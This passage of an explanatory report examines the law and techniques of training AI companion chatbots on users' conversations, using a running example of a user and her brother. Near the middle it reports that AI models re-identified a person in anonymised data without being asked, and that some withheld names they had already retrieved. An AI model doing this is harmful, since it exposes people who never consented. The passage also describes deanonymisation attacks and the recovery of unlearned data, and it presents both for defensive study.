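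The provider should therefore ask for explicit consent and train only on conversations with people who agree, as the Belgian decision requires for sensitive data. It may need explicit consent just to let Mara talk about her health, so it could ask separately about training at the same time. If a tenth of users agreed and talked about health as often as everyone else, the provider would have a million conversations, including 50,000 with health facts that it could use openly. It would still need the filter, because Mara can't consent for the people she talks about.

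### When a voice or a face is biometric data

A recording of Mara's voice is personal data, but it isn't automatically biometric data under Article 9. The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data resulting from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 covers such data only when the purpose is to identify a person uniquely. Under Recital 51, photographs likewise become biometric data only when a controller processes them by technical means that allow identification.

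Article 9's biometric rule doesn't apply if the provider only stores Mara's recording, transcribes it and deletes it. It does apply if the provider turns her voice into a voiceprint, a set of measurements that software can compare with later recordings, and uses it to log her in. Likewise, the rule applies to video if an avatar unlocks her account by recognising her face, but not if it only tracks whether she is smiling, which doesn't require identifying her.

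The rule can get in the way of a useful safeguard. Suppose Jon visits and talks while the avatar is listening. The provider could compare every voice in the room with Mara's voiceprint and discard whatever doesn't match. But to reject Jon's voice, the software would have to measure it too, and he hasn't agreed to that. Deleting his measurements within a second would reduce the intrusion, but probably wouldn't remove the need for an exception. The provider could avoid the problem by separating the speakers in a recording without trying to identify them.

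Training a model to speak in Mara's voice is harder to classify. The biometric rule may not cover it, because the provider's purpose is to imitate her rather than identify her. Yet the model might pass her bank's voice check, which is a greater danger than most voiceprints pose. The GDPR's ordinary rules would still protect her, since a model built to mimic her voice contains personal data about her.

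A recording can also be sensitive for reasons unrelated to identification. Slurred speech, a tremor or breathlessness may reveal an illness. A provider that trains a model to predict panic attacks from audio is processing health data, whoever is speaking. Read literally, the ruling on deduction might even make every video sensitive, because faces often suggest ethnic origin. Recital 51 weighs against such a broad reading, at least for ordinary photographs.

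### Jon's position

Mara also told the avatar that Jon had started drinking after he lost his job. Unlike his debts, this is probably special category data, because it concerns his health.

Mara's consent can't cover her brother Jon's drinking, because the GDPR requires consent from the person the data are about, and being his sister doesn't let her consent for him. Jon also didn't make his drinking public by telling his family. If the provider trains on that conversation, it seems to have no exception to rely on, and the rule on mixed data could then block training on the rest of the conversation too, even though Mara agreed to the use of everything she said about herself.

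The same logic seems to rule out replies as well, since the avatar also processes Jon's health data when it answers Mara. If that were unlawful, a chatbot could not lawfully answer anyone who asked how to help a depressed brother. The provider could argue that the reply is part of Mara's private life, because the GDPR exempts what people do for purely personal or household purposes and the provider is only carrying out her request on her behalf. This is harder to argue under Recital 18, which says that the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities. The provider could still try the argument for replies, but not for training, which it does for its own purposes.

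Jon would also find it hard to learn about any of this. Article 14 requires a controller to inform people when it gets their data from someone else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The provider knows him only as "Jon" or "my brother", so it would have to investigate him to send him a notice. It is reasonable to spare him that investigation, but without a notice he is unable to object.

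China's rule on sensitive information also leaves the people users talk about unprotected. The practical way to protect them is to leave passages about them out of training.

### The Irish statement on email and private messages

Mara chose what to tell the avatar about Jon. But if she connects an agent to her email so it can draft replies, it can read every message he has sent her, along with those from her doctor, her colleagues and people she hardly knows.

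On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission published a statement about such agents and other "personalised intelligence tools". In the weeks before, it had raised "critical data protection concerns" with several global technology companies that it supervises for the whole EU. The Commission called the scale of agents' access to private communications unprecedented. It was especially concerned about people who write to someone who uses an agent, since they are unlikely to know that the agent exists or may process their messages.

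Several of the companies dropped plans to train on data that an agent or similar tool extracts from private message services. The Commission obtained "clear commitments" from them that training on private communications "will not now happen". It considers such training a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users, and not compliant with the GDPR. It promised to make sure the companies keep their commitments and to take further regulatory action where necessary.

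The Commission was less absolute about special category data, such as health data in apps that people connect to an agent. It told the companies that they may not train on such data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which could allow training with explicit consent. Several companies have committed not to train on special category data, but discussions on this and other issues are continuing. The Commission and authorities elsewhere in Europe are also still assessing other uses of personal data for training and other data-protection questions about agents.

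The Commission didn't say which articles of the GDPR the planned training would break. The position of people like Jon is probably a large part of the problem. He wrote to his sister, had no reason to expect that a technology company would learn from his message, and couldn't have refused. Mara's consent, however clear, wouldn't change that. The Commission also reminded people of their right to opt out of training and encouraged them to read companies' policies, which is useful advice for Mara but not for someone without an account.

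The Commission also did not name the companies, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* points out, or publish the wording of their commitments. The wording could matter a great deal. Suppose the agent reads Jon's email and tells Mara that he owes another €2,000. The amount came from her inbox, but it now also appears in her chat with the agent. A commitment that covered only the original email would achieve little if the company could train on the chat. The Commission referred to data that companies extract "through interactions with an agent", which suggests that the chat should be covered too. It is less certain whether that would include a message Mara pasted into the chat herself.

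The commitments probably don't cover Mara's ordinary conversations with her avatar. The Commission gave email and direct messaging as its examples of private communication services, and its reminder about opt-outs would make little sense if it thought all training on chats was unlawful. Email also differs from these conversations because it always involves someone else, who made no choice about the agent, even if what Mara tells her avatar is more private than most of her email.

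The statement is also not a binding decision. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, describes supervision as a voluntary process, distinct from formal inquiries. Through it, the authority tries to influence products before companies launch them. The December commitments appear to come from this process. It allows the authority to step in early, whereas in the Replika and Scatter Lab cases authorities acted after the companies had used people's conversations. But outsiders can't check promises they haven't seen, and no court has tested the Commission's view that the training would be unlawful.

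### American lawsuits over recorded calls

In the United States, people whom an AI agent recorded without their agreement have relied on wiretapping laws that long predate chatbots. Federal law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation agrees. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to the recording, and people can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving that they lost money.

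*Brewer v. Otter.ai*, a proposed class action filed in a federal court in California in August 2025, concerns software that joins online meetings and transcribes them. The plaintiff, Justin Brewer, had no Otter account but took part in a Zoom call that the software recorded. He alleges that Otter used such recordings to train its speech recognition without getting everyone's permission, and that it left the account holder to ask the other participants. If he is right, Otter did much the same as a provider that treats Mara's consent as covering Jon.

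The plaintiff in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* called a Domino's restaurant to order a pizza and reached an AI agent supplied by another company, ConverseNow. The plaintiff alleges that ConverseNow recorded the call and used such recordings to improve its own products. In August 2025, a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that ConverseNow trained on the call.

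Training matters in these cases even though the wiretapping laws don't mention it. A supplier that only records calls for a restaurant can argue that it is no different from the restaurant's own tape recorder. A supplier that also uses the calls to build its own products looks more like an outsider listening in. In *Ambriz v. Google*, the court asked only whether the supplier was capable of using the calls this way.

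These laws would protect Jon only in some situations. If the avatar recorded him talking privately in Mara's kitchen in California, he might have a claim. If Mara told the avatar about his debts while he was out, wiretapping law would not protect him, because he was not part of the conversation. Under the GDPR, the information is personal data about him in both situations.

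## Safeguards before and during training

In practice, Jon's protection depends mostly on how the provider handles Mara's recordings. Some safeguards keep a conversation from reaching the provider or the training set. Others limit what people can learn from the text or what a model can retain from it.

### Signs, switches and private modes

A recording light or a spoken notice lets everyone in the room know that the microphone is on. Either costs almost nothing, and CNIL lists a pre-recorded voice message among the ways to inform people. If Jon visits and hears that the avatar is recording, he can ask Mara to turn it off. A light won't help him if the phone is lying face down, and no notice helps when he isn't there. A notice that mentions only recording also doesn't inform him about training, which he is less likely to guess.

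In a private mode, like the temporary chats described earlier, a companion's avatar doesn't remember the conversation, and the provider may still see what the user says. Mireshghallah and Li report that xAI could view "private" conversations with its chatbot Grok for moderation. Mara would also have to turn the mode on in advance, so a button that takes the last ten minutes off the record would suit a voice companion better.

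Separate switches for memory and training let Mara keep the avatar's memory without contributing to the next model. CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026) recommends a simple, easy-to-find checkbox and adds that objecting must not affect people's use of the service. The provider loses some training data, but the switches take little engineering. Neither switch clearly covers some data, such as rated conversations and the memory summaries that reviewers see. The training switch should cover this data too, along with any profile built from it.

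### Keeping recordings for less time

Early deletion protects Mara from a leak of her full recordings, which would hurt her more than any other leak. CNIL points out that an attacker may find it easier to reach training data through an ordinary software flaw than to run a membership inference attack. This is a good reason to prioritize deletion over more elaborate protections.

A provider could delete the audio once it has a transcript, and the transcript once it has chosen its training excerpts. It would then have less material for investigating abuse or retraining the model later. As a compromise, CNIL allows developers to keep data for maintaining or improving a product if they store it separately and only authorised people can open it.

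A company with a short retention period can still keep some chats for much longer. According to Mireshghallah and Li, in 2025 Anthropic could keep chats flagged by its safety classifiers for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Google kept chats that human reviewers had seen, even if the user deleted their history. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats that users had deleted, because of a lawsuit by the *New York Times*. Chats about subjects such as panic attacks are presumably more likely to be flagged by safety classifiers, so companies may keep the most intimate chats longest.

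### The impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a written impact assessment before processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The controller must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures against them. CNIL strongly recommends an assessment for AI development when a project meets at least two of its criteria, which include sensitive data, large-scale collection, vulnerable people and innovative technology. Mara's provider would meet several of these.

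Writing the assessment takes mostly staff time. It benefits people only if the provider writes it early enough to change the design and then acts on it. Luka's assessment was undated, so nobody could establish whether it was written in time. A useful assessment would include figures, such as how many names the provider's filter missed in a sample of real chats, and would name someone who can stop the training if the figure is too high. CNIL also encourages developers to publish their assessments, leaving out trade secrets if necessary.

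### Removing names and numbers

A redaction filter finds the parts of a text that identify someone and deletes them or replaces them with tags. OpenAI's Privacy Filter looks for eight kinds of information: names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*). Illness, debt and family ties aren't on the list. The model card warns against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity.

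OpenAI notes that the filter can run on a user's own device, so a provider could mask names before any text leaves Mara's phone. The avatar would still need a record of who Jon is, but the phone could store it.

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested the filter on 32 datasets. *REDACT* (2026) compared Presidio, Microsoft's widely used free tool, with large language models on highly sensitive details.

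| Filter | Text | Personal details found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | General | 85% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Medical | 82% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Financial | 49% |
| Presidio | Highly sensitive details | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Highly sensitive details | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Highly sensitive details | 77% |

The two studies used different texts and rules, so the first three rows aren't comparable with the others. Uppala counted a detail as found only if the filter marked exactly where it began and ended, so some of the details counted as missed were partly marked. The filter did much better on email addresses and phone numbers, which have a regular format, than on people's names. It recognised almost no names in Ukrainian or Persian news text, so the protection Mara gets may depend on her language.

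Real conversations show the same weakness. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found 201 messages that still contained personal details, including 159 names, in tutoring chats that a company had already redacted with Presidio. The redaction had also removed a lot of harmless material. Of the items tagged as phone numbers, 93% were not personal information, presumably because maths lessons are full of numbers. On medical text, about two-thirds of what OpenAI's filter marked was wrong by Uppala's strict count. A companion trained on such text would learn from conversations with harmless content missing.

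Any claim about the share of identifiers removed also depends on what counts as an identifier. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled a public test set, counting a number as an identifier only if the text gave some sign of what it was. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, between 59% and 86% of the items labelled in either version were labelled only in the original. A provider that advertises "99% removed" should therefore publish its definition of an identifier.

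### Recognising people without their names

Even a filter that removed every identifier would leave what users say about their lives, which can be sensitive in itself. WildChat's creators removed identifiers before publishing its conversations, but *PromptPET* (2026) uses 3,319 of the published dialogues in which GPT-4 still found sensitive information.

Several teams have tried to identify the people in a set of 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic published with identifiers removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific publications, using ordinary models with web search. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), an agent proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists, nine of which appeared correct. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.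 Scientists are easy targets because they describe work they have published, whereas there is no comparable published record of Mara's panic attacks.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 30 ChatGPT conversations in which names, email addresses and file paths had been masked. An agent that could search the web was given all 30 and correctly identified one person by combining location, affiliation, job, research topic and the timing of events. One case can't show how often this would succeed, and the researchers could confirm the match only because the logs came from a group of at most 12 people. The method still matters for companion chatbots, because they ask follow-up questions and each answer adds a detail that could be combined with others in this way.

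Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 old AOL search histories, chosen because they contained repeated references to the same places, jobs, institutions or interests. The agent identified ten people. Six months of conversations with an avatar would probably contain at least as many clues to a person's identity.

To compare defences, Wen and Li needed transcripts whose subjects' identities they knew, so they had a model write 822 invented interviews based on public information about real people. They then tested several kinds of editing on 143 interviews that at least one AI system had traced to the right person.

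| Change to the transcript | Text changed | Average identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar items masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Passages removed by a model trained on earlier attacks | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

The rates are high because all these people had put information about themselves online and because the cases most likely to be missed had already dropped out. The differences between rows are more informative. Masking names helped much less than removing the combination of details that pointed to someone. Using false details worked about as well as removing them and took less editing, but some systems treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Strangers are also at risk, because when a system had found the right name in its search results but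 gave another answer, it usually named the wrong person.

Someone who knows Jon wouldn't need web search. A brother who lost his job, started drinking and borrowed money is enough for a neighbour.

### Replacing Mara's name with a code

Pseudonymisation would replace Mara's account name with a code and store the key separately. This stops a casual reader from looking her up, but all her evening conversations stay linked under one code, which gives an attacker more clues to combine.

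WildChat shows how a code can help link a person's conversations even without their name. The dataset contains a scrambled version of each user's IP address and their approximate location. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used these to link conversations that might come from the same user, though it treats the results with caution. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) also linked chats from different IP addresses when they seemed to come from one person. Both papers did this for research.

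It is probably best for a small team to keep the link between each user and their conversations while it assembles the training set, and to remove that link from what reviewers and engineers receive. If the provider instead gave every conversation its own code and kept no link, it would struggle to find a user's conversations if that user objected to their use, or to limit how much any one user contributes.

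### Sensitive topics and human readers

Leaving out conversations about health, debt or sex protects people better than masking their names, but a filter that catches nearly all of them still misses thousands at a large provider. People also find it hard to judge how sensitive something is. In *REDACT*, sensitivity ratings agreed 90.5% of the time, but the reported kappa was only 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 87%.

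Strict exclusion also disadvantages minorities. *ShareChat* (2025), a public set of chatbot conversations, excluded conversations mainly in languages that its check for leftover identifiers didn't cover. CNIL suggests deleting rare or outlying records to limit memorisation, which would remove the unusual family stories that a model is most likely to retain. If a provider did this thoroughly, its companion would learn least from people with unusual lives.

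Limiting human review addresses a harm that occurs even if the model retains nothing. The provider could use fewer reviewers, show them short excerpts and hide the memory summary. It would lose some useful judgements, since Meta found trained reviewers more reliable than users' own reactions. These limits also conflict with redaction. De Bourcy and colleagues recommend keeping human review for medical and other sensitive text because the filter makes mistakes, so somebody may have to read Mara's account to check that others can safely read it. A small trained team could do that without exposing her account to hundreds of contractors.

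Replacing human readers with AI doesn't fully solve this. Ko and colleagues gave models an ordinary business analysis task with two small tables, one of them anonymised. Claude 4.5 matched the one person who appeared in both in 70% to 80% of cases, without being asked to identify anyone. A privacy instruction cut the rate to about 7%. Wen and Li found that similar instructions made models name fewer people, but in 37% of the answers where a model withheld a name, it had already retrieved that name. An AI reviewer should therefore have no access to the web or to other users' data.

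### Synthetic conversations

The provider could have a model write new conversations based on real ones, and train on those instead of Mara's words. How much this protects her depends on how closely the new conversations follow the original. If the new text is about "Sara", whose brother Tom has debts and began drinking after he lost his job, anyone who knows the family will recognise it.

Wen and Li's interviews were synthetic too, and the five most successful AI set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the 822 people the interviews were based on. This is close to a worst case, because each interview was meant to preserve one real person's details. CNIL warns that synthetic data aren't automatically anonymous.

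A safer method would have a model simulate users based on patterns shared by many real users, such as a dislike of lists among people who are upset. The resulting conversations would be less realistic, since models simulate users poorly. The provider would also still need a legal basis for processing the real conversations to find the patterns.

### Differential privacy

Redaction changes the text, whereas differential privacy changes the training. The limit it sets on any one record's effect has an exact definition.

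Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a certain record and the other doesn't. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here exp(ε) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power ε (epsilon). For example, S could be all the models that complete "My brother Jon owes" with the right sum. If ε = 1 and δ (delta) = 0, including the record can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.72. If training without the record produced such a model by luck once in 1,000 runs, training with it would do so at most about 2.72 times in 1,000. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the record was in the training set could become at most about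 73% sure after studying the model. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance for results that break this limit. It must be tiny because a process that simply publishes each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, that process would publish one record on average. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers usually set δ well below one divided by the number of people.

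The training software calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a set size, sums the changes across a large batch, and adds random noise. The noise hides the effect of any single example but also makes learning less precise.

Later use of the finished model cannot weaken the differential privacy guarantee unless someone goes back to the data. Training repeatedly on the same conversations weakens it, because the values of ε add up. By the simplest calculation, 12 monthly versions trained on the same conversations with ε = 1 each would give a total of 12. Differential privacy also doesn't secure the stored recordings or limit who can read them.

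### Protecting one message or one person

The "record" in the definition can be one message or everything a person has said, and this choice matters as much as ε. Suppose Mara contributes 200 messages and the provider guarantees ε = 1 for each message, with δ = 0. Removing one message can change the probability of a training result by a factor of up to exp(1), so removing all 200 can change it by a factor of up to exp(200), a number with 87 digits. The guarantee for Mara as a person is therefore ε = 200, which rules out practically nothing.

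This is a worst case. Two hundred messages about different things would probably reveal far less than the limit allows. But if most of them mention Jon's debts, those messages all push the model in the same direction.

*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies differential privacy to individual prompts. For a companion, it is better to apply it to all of a person's messages together. The provider could accept at most ten messages from each user with ε = 0.1 per message, giving each user a total of ε = 1. It could also combine all of Mara's examples into one change to the weights and limit the size of that change. Either way, it must use less data from its most talkative users or add more noise.

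Protecting Jon requires yet another privacy unit, because he can appear in more than one user's data. If his mother also tells her companion about his debts, he appears in two users' data, and a guarantee of ε = 1 per user gives him only the weaker guarantee of ε = 2.

### What private training costs

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee applies to each of these sequences separately.

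Google trained VaultGemma on web documents, code and science articles, not chats, but the same unit would be a poor fit for a companion. When δ isn't zero, it also grows with each extra sequence. By the step-by-step calculation, the guarantee gives a person no protection once they have contributed 13 sequences, or about 10,000 words. Mara would say that much in a little over an hour. A more precise calculation might raise that limit, but is unlikely to raise it enough to cover six months of conversation.

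The team found no memorisation in VaultGemma. Given the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, the model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every ordinary version of Gemma reproduced some. However, the loss of quality was large. On easy science questions (ARC-E), VaultGemma scored 51.8, compared with 71.3 for the similar-sized Gemma 3 and 51.1 for an older GPT-2 model. On trivia questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2, Gemma 3 scored 39.8 and GPT-2 scored 6.0. The team puts VaultGemma roughly five years behind ordinary models. Privacy accounts for only part of the gap with Gemma 3, which also used newer training methods.

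A companion's maker would more likely take an existing model and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on chats. This can protect Mara's chats, but not the model's original training data. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) found that it reduced both exposure and the success of membership inference. The loss of quality depended on the fine-tuning method, and adjusting all the weights gave the best balance between privacy and quality.

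*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured the loss in two small models:

| Model and fine-tuning | Sorting news by topic | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Exact answers on a personal-details task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary | 90.1% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ε = 8 | 77.1% | 48.3% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ε = 3 | 75.3% | 46.2% | 44.2% |
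| VaultGemma 1B, ordinary | 90.7% | 59.9% | 92.2% |
| VaultGemma 1B, ε = 8 | 83.9% | 37.7% | 62.8% |
| VaultGemma 1B, ε = 3 | 82.5% | 36.3% | 59.5% |

Guessing would score about 33% on the sentence task, so VaultGemma learned very little there. Most of the loss came from using differential privacy at all, and moving from ε = 8 to ε = 3 lowered scores by only another one to three points. Yet ε = 8 allows a probability to change by a factor of almost 3,000, while ε = 3 allows a factor of about 20. A provider that accepts the loss from using differential privacy may as well choose ε = 3. Larger models may lose less. None of these tasks measures how well a companion comforts someone.

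The provider could also fine-tune a model with differential privacy, have it write synthetic conversations, and train the companion on those. The synthetic conversations would carry the first model's privacy guarantee. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work finding that private text generation makes the language worse. As its title indicates, it also considers a second drawback, invented facts.

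### Training on Mara's phone

In federated learning, recordings stay on users' devices. The provider sends the current model to many phones. Each phone trains it on its own user's conversations and sends back only the changes to the weights, called an update. The provider averages the updates, uses the result to improve the model and repeats the process. Google has combined this method with differential privacy to train word-prediction models for its Gboard keyboard.

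The method removes the central store of training conversations, and with it the risk of the worst leak. It uses battery power and data traffic, and a phone can train only a fairly small model. The provider also can't read the chats to label or check them, so learning from the user's next message, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do, would suit a phone better than methods that rely on reviewers.

An update can still reveal what a user wrote. Many models have a first layer with a separate row of numbers for each token, and training on a sentence changes only the rows for the tokens it contains. If Mara's phone sent its raw changes, the provider could see that she had used "panic" and "debts" without receiving the sentence. An attacker can sometimes recover the whole sentence by searching for text that would produce the same update.

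Phones can prevent this by masking their updates so that the provider learns only the total from many users. The finished model may still memorise some of the training data, so developers also add differential privacy. The provider still decides why and how the training happens, so it needs a legal basis even when the training runs on Mara's phone.

### The safeguards applied to Mara and Jon

Safeguards don't remove the need to ask Mara for consent. CNIL gives the example of an online coaching service that wants to build a chatbot from its clients' conversations. The clients expect confidentiality, so the service needs their consent. An AI companion offered for emotional support seems closer to that service than to a shop's chatbot, and using Mara's health data requires explicit consent anyway.

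If the user agrees, the provider should delete the audio after transcribing it, mask names in the transcript on her phone, and take at most ten short excerpts from her six months of conversations, leaving out passages about other people. It should train on the excerpts with user-level differential privacy, then test whether the trained model reveals rare details from them.

Mara's complaint in the fourth month, "Please, no lists. Just talk to me", would make a good excerpt because it contains no health fact and doesn't mention Jon. The avatar's list of breathing exercises hints at panic attacks, so the provider could replace it with a list on another subject. The next model could then learn the same lesson about lists without being trained on the part of the conversation that Mara would least like a stranger to read.

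Leaving the passages about Jon out of the training data protects him most, because it works even if people could recognise him from them. The provider's filter will miss some of these passages, and differential privacy would then limit what the model retains from them. A private copy of the model for Mara alone is different, because it is meant to depend on what she says. The provider should keep that copy on her phone and never collect updates from it.

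To ask Mara how Jon is doing, the avatar must also keep a readable record of his debts in its memory. Safeguards applied during training do not protect that record. Its safety depends on who can open it, how long the provider keeps it and how well the provider secures its servers.

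## Objection, withdrawal and deletion after training

Suppose Mara agreed, on a plain consent screen, to let the provider train on her conversations, and the provider trained its new model partly on excerpts from them. A month after the model's release, she changes her mind. The GDPR gives people three ways to act on that decision.

A person can object under Article 21 only to a use based on legitimate interest or a public task. They must give reasons based on their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override their interests or needs the data for legal claims. A person can withdraw consent under Article 7 without giving reasons, and the company can't refuse. They can also ask the company to erase their data under Article 17, but only on one of the grounds the article lists, such as a successful objection, a withdrawal that leaves the company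 with no other legal basis, or unlawful processing.

| | Objection | Withdrawal of consent | Erasure request, if a ground applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored recording | The company may keep it for other uses, such as memory | The same | The company deletes it, unless an exception applies |
| Training sets already built | It stops using the person's excerpts, unless it has compelling grounds | It stops using them | It deletes the excerpts it can still link to the person |
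| Released model | Affected only if it contains their personal data | The past training stays lawful, but any of their data in the model needs a legal basis | Affected only if it contains their personal data |
| Later models | No training on their data | No training on their data | No training on their data |

Because Mara consented to training on her recordings, she would withdraw that consent to stop further training. The avatar could still remember her, because its memory has a separate legal basis. If she also wanted the recordings deleted, she would have to request erasure, and the avatar would then forget the last six months.

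The training excerpts are harder to find if the provider has removed the link between them and Mara's account. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* accepts that an organisation needn't keep identifying details in a dataset just so that people can withdraw, provided they knew this when they agreed. But if the provider cut the link the day after collecting an excerpt, Mara would have only one day in which withdrawing could affect it, which is another reason to keep the link until training starts.

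She can have a claim on the released model only if it contains personal data about her. If it does, the provider is still storing and using those data, and the rule that protects past training doesn't clearly cover that. The provider could cite legitimate interest as its legal basis for running the model now. That might cover data about her dislike of lists, but not data about her panic attacks, because those are health data and legitimate interest doesn't satisfy Article 9.

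The last row of the table also leaves out that developers often build a new version by continuing to train the old one. Even if the provider excluded Mara's excerpts from every later training set, the new version could still keep whatever the current weights have retained from them.

### What Jon can do

Jon has the same rights to object and to ask for erasure, but he doesn't know there is anything to object to. He could write to every companion maker he can think of and ask what data it holds about him, but a provider that searched for "Jon" would find thousands of people. The GDPR doesn't oblige it to work out which one he is unless he supplies more information.

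CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* recommends that organisations tell people which details would help identify them, such as a username or an audio recording. Jon would have to give his sister's name and the story of his debts, which may be more than the company already knows. The company also couldn't easily confirm that it had found him without revealing that Mara confides in a companion.

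Mara can delete the passages about Jon if she thinks of it and the app lets her delete single conversations. Otherwise, his best hope is probably a supervisory authority. The EDPB notes in Opinion 28/2024 that authorities may order a company to erase unlawfully processed data even if nobody has requested it, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed this power in 2024. An authority that found a provider training on users' stories about their relatives could therefore protect Jon without knowing who he is.

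### Retraining the model, or part of it

The surest way to remove Mara's influence is to retrain the model without her excerpts. How long this takes depends on when the developer used them in training. The maker of an AI companion has probably fine-tuned an existing model, so it could return to the copy it had before using her conversations and repeat only the fine-tuning. Cursor can complete the whole cycle in five hours. A developer that used chats to build its base model would have to repeat months of work.

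CNIL allows developers to retrain models periodically so that one run handles many requests, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. Developers must then supply the updated model to its users, and their contracts may require customers to use only regularly updated versions.

The provider could also plan for deletion by training in separable parts. It could divide its users into 20 groups, train a small add-on to the model for each group, and combine the add-ons' predictions when the avatar replies. If Mara withdrew, the provider would retrain only her group's add-on, without her conversations.

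The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If ten users in random groups withdraw, the provider has to retrain eight of the 20 add-ons on average. If 100 withdraw, it will almost certainly have to retrain nearly all of them. Each add-on also learns from only a twentieth of the conversations, which may make the avatar worse.

### Unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of training it again. A common approach uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. The developer adjusts the weights to minimise

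λ × (loss on other conversations) − (loss on Mara's excerpts).

The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting Mara's words. The first term keeps it good at predicting everyone else's, and λ sets that term's weight. If λ is too small, the model may lose abilities unrelated to her.

The provider needs Mara's excerpts to run the unlearning, so it has to do that before deleting them. If it has already deleted them, or can no longer tell which were hers, it can't run the unlearning.

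A successfully unlearned model should behave like one that never saw the data. A model that refuses to answer questions about a user may still have the information in its weights, so refusal isn't enough. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) describes a stricter check called relearning. The tester trains both the unlearned model and a model that never saw the data on related facts, leaving out the facts to be tested. If the unlearned model recovers the missing facts faster than the other model, it probably still contained some of the information before this training.

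### Whether the information comes back

Compressing a model can undo unlearning. Companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run or small enough for a phone. The usual method, quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values (16 in the 4-bit version). If the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, the old and new weights both round to 0.5, so compression erases the change.

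Compressing a model can restore knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, because the changes to the weights can be small enough to disappear in rounding. *QUAIL* (2026) found that, with standard unlearning methods, more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same 4-bit value as before unlearning. In 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning with methods designed to keep the model useful, and 83% once the models were compressed to 4 bits.

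*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Compressing the model to 4 bits brought back content even when the uncompressed model had passed a compliance check, while compressing it to 8 bits did no harm. None of the methods removed content thoroughly, kept the model useful and withstood compression all at once. A provider should therefore test the version its users will run, particularly if it puts the model on Mara's phone.

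Newer methods do better, though not uniformly. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports scores for how much a model could still reproduce a set of news articles or books, or answer questions about them, after unlearning them. Lower scores mean better forgetting.

| Material and test | After 4-bit compression | Change caused by compression |
|---|---|---|
| News, reproducing passages | 5.79 | +4.69 |
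| News, answering questions | 28.80 | +9.43 |
| Books, reproducing passages | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Books, answering questions | 25.48 | −5.42 |

The method still worked well on books, but on news the question-answering score rose by almost half. This matters because a stranger could learn about Jon's debts without seeing Mara's exact words.

The best result comes from *RepSelect* (2026), in which neither compression nor further training on harmless text raised the probability of the unlearned answers by more than 0.1 points. Training on text closer to the forgotten subject was a stronger attack. The test concerned biology, where many documents repeat the same facts, so the result may not hold for a detail that appears in one person's chats.

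*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to Mara's case. It found that changing how a tester picks words from the model's probabilities recovered far more private information than compression did. One unlearning method had put the information into an inverted form that the tester could still read.

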